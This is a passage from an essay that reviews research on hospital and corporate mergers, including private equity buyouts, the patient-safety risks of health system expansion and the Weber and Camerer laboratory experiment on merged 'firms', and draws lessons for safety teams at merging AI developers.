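The effect of private equity ownership varies even within medicine. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary care practices, and a modest fall in emergency visits. The rural hospitals that Jiang and colleagues studied had more to gain from a merger than most, because many such hospitals are short of money and specialists, and a larger owner can supply both. The benefit was clearest for heart attacks, while complications after planned surgery fell no faster than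 at independent hospitals.

Outside medicine, one result points firmly the other way. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after private equity firms bought publicly traded American companies. The companies also broke workplace safety rules less often. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall in injuries at 11 to 15 percent. The job cuts fell mostly on sites with a relatively low risk of injury, so closures of dangerous sites are unlikely to explain the improvement.

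In an earlier draft, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) reported no such fall at companies that were already private. They linked the improvement to relief from stock market pressure for short-term results. xAI has moved in the opposite direction, from private ownership to a listed parent, although Musk's voting control may protect it from some of that pressure.

The hospital and workplace results may differ because the buyers cut different kinds of jobs. Earlier research found that private equity firms reduced staffing at the hospitals they bought, and falls and infections become more common when there are too few nurses. Cutting office jobs at a manufacturer does not remove a safeguard in the same way. If so, the list of jobs a buyer plans to cut would be a better guide to safety than the type of buyer. Workplace injuries are also a limited measure of safety, since BP's injury rate at Texas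 City was low shortly before the explosion.

### Unfamiliar patients, equipment and settings

These comparisons don't show exactly how a merger harms a patient. *The risks to patient safety from health system expansions* (Haas, Gawande and Reynolds, 2018) describes three ways it can happen, all involving competent staff working in unfamiliar conditions. The research drew on discussions among leaders of Harvard's hospitals and interviews with more than 70 people, mostly doctors.

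The first danger is that a merger can bring in patients a hospital may not be prepared to treat. *Hospital mergers and the risk to patient safety* (Haas, Berry and Reynolds, 2018) describes an emergency department that began to see more children after its hospital joined a larger network. Doctors base a child's dose on weight in kilograms, but the department had no reliable way to convert from pounds, and a paediatrician accidentally gave a child twice the correct dose of a seizure drug. The paediatrician knew how to treat children, and the department presumably worked well for adults, but the error arose because neither had prepared to work with the other.

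The second is unfamiliar equipment and procedures. Merged hospitals often standardise supplies, drug lists and computer systems to save money. A doctor who is working out how to use a new pump has less attention for the patient and may use the pump wrongly. A standard system could be safer in the long run but still cause errors while people learn it.

The third danger, which Haas considers the most common, arises when doctors work at a hospital they don't know. One anaesthetist had trouble finding the room where a patient had stopped breathing. Another doctor told the researchers, "I just don't know how to get things done around here." Haas once sent an obstetrician to a partner hospital after receiving firm assurances that no doctor there would have more than three patients in active labour at once. She recalls in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Susan Haas, MD, MSc* (2019) that the obstetrician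 delivered 11 babies alone in 24 hours. A backup doctor's name was on the wall, but the staff did not usually call for backup.

A merged AI developer's safety framework could have the same problem. It might name an executive who can stop a launch, while everyone at the acquired lab knows nobody ever contacts her. A tester from the other lab would learn this only by working there or by asking what happened the last time somebody found a fault.

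Haas compares hospitals unfavourably with airlines, which follow a systematic process before putting pilots in unfamiliar planes after a merger. CRICO's *Ariadne Labs System Expansion Toolkit* describes a guide her group wrote to questions that clinical leaders should discuss before a deal, covering emergencies, responsibilities, equipment and culture. CRICO, the hospitals' malpractice insurer, paid for the work. The guide addresses a real gap. LaPointe's *Healthcare Mergers, Consolidation Increase Patient Safety Risks* reports that the teams that arrange hospital deals typically have little expertise in patient safety. But the evidence that the guide helps is anecdotal, and the interviews cannot show how often such errors happen or whether they are more common after mergers than before.

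### An experiment with private shorthand

Researchers cannot order real companies to merge, but they can create tiny ones in a laboratory. Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, put students in pairs, which they called firms. Both members of a pair had the same 16 pictures of offices. In each round, the experimenters showed one student, the manager, eight of the pictures in a particular order. The manager described them aloud, and the other student, the employee, had to pick them out in the same order. Faster pairs earned more. A 60-second round, for example, paid each student 80 cents.

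The pairs played 20 rounds, taking turns as manager. At first they needed long descriptions, but each pair developed a shorthand that worked very well for its members and meant little to anyone else. One pair began by describing three people, their clothes, their hair and the charts on their computers, and after several rounds just called the picture "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

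The experimenters then merged two pairs. One student from the acquiring pair became the permanent manager and described pictures to two employees at once, their old partner and a student from the other pair. The fourth student dropped out. The merged group played ten more rounds.

| Stage | Average time per round, in seconds |
|---|---|
| First round | 249 |
| Tenth round | 95 |
| Last round before the merger | 48 |
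| First round after the merger | 130 |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 |
| Last five rounds after the merger | 61 |

All 11 merged groups were slower in their first five rounds than the original pairs had been in their last five. The old partners slowed down too, averaging 114 seconds in the first round after the merger, compared with 146 for the newcomers. The old partners knew the shorthand but had to wait while the manager explained each picture to the newcomer.

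To test whether size alone slowed the merged groups, Weber and Camerer ran five sessions in which three students worked together from the start. These groups were as fast as the pairs, so the delay probably came from the clash between two vocabularies.

Before the merger, the students guessed how long the merged group would take on average over its ten rounds. They could see both pairs' past times, and the student who dropped out could win up to $10 for an accurate guess. The pairs had averaged 52 seconds in their last five rounds. The average guess for the merged group was 69 seconds, but the actual average was 86, so the students foresaw only half of the slowdown. Of the 43 guesses, 33 were too optimistic.

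The students also tended to blame each other. On a nine-point scale of competence, the newcomers rated their old manager 6.7 on average and their new one 4.8. The old partners rated their manager above the newcomer, even though they recognised that the newcomer's task was harder. One manager who called a picture "coffee mugs" lost patience with a newcomer who identified it by the cupboard in the background. Staff at a merged AI developer could similarly mistake a difference in vocabulary for incompetence and push out a tester whose knowledge they needed.

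The merged groups did the work with three people instead of four. After adjusting for that saving, Weber and Camerer found that the merged groups had overtaken the original pairs by the sixth round. A company might accept a short slowdown in return for a permanent saving, but a safety team's slowdown might coincide with a launch.

The students shared a goal and had nothing to protect, whereas merging companies may have rival managers and jobs at stake, so Weber and Camerer argue that real mergers should be harder. But real companies can prepare. Some students asked for a few minutes to talk before the merged rounds began, and Weber and Camerer suggested that future experiments test whether such preparation helps.

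AI developers face a worse version of the vocabulary problem, because they sometimes use the same word for different things, as OpenAI and Microsoft do with "High". In the experiment, a newcomer who heard an unfamiliar name hesitated, which revealed the misunderstanding, but a safety team that hears a familiar label has no reason to hesitate. Two merging teams could predict how often they will agree before they rerun their old models on both sets of tests, then compare the prediction with the results to see whether they share the students' optimism.

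### Cultural difference in real mergers

Evidence from real companies on whether cultural differences damage mergers is weaker. Weber and Camerer reviewed two kinds of study. In one, researchers ask employees to recall how similar the two firms were before the merger, then compare the answers with later performance. In the other, they take the same information from published case histories. Both kinds suggest that similar firms combine more successfully.

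The outcome of a merger can bias the evidence about it. Employees who like how a merger turned out may remember the two firms as more alike than they were, and those who hated it may have left before the survey. Authors also prefer to write about spectacular successes and failures. More studies of the same kind would reduce chance errors but would not remove these biases. The laboratory experiment avoids them, but it reduces culture to the names people give to a picture.

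### Why rare disasters escape these studies

The hospital studies suggest that a change of owner rarely improves care by itself and sometimes makes it worse, though the results vary a good deal with what the buyer brings and what it cuts. They provide much less evidence about disasters, because statistical comparisons need many events and disasters are rare.

Changes in even moderately rare harms are hard to detect. Kannan and colleagues found that infections after certain operations doubled from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000 at hospitals after private equity firms bought them, while the rate fell at the other hospitals. But there were so few of these operations that the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers included two of the rarest harms, air bubbles in the bloodstream and transfusions of incompatible blood, in the total but did not examine them separately.

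A disaster like the Texas City explosion is much rarer still. If one hospital in 1,000 had a catastrophic failure each year and a merger doubled that risk, researchers following 246 acquired hospitals for three years (738 hospital-years) would expect about 1.5 catastrophes instead of 0.7. They would have a 23 percent chance of seeing none. If the mergers had no effect, that chance would be 48 percent. Finding no catastrophes would therefore be only weak evidence that the mergers were safe. Researchers would have to follow the same hospitals for about 40 years to expect 20 catastrophes instead of 10, a difference large enough to stand out from chance.

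Researchers cannot yet compare even common harms at AI developers, because only a few developers have combined and no public body records their failures the way Medicare records infections.
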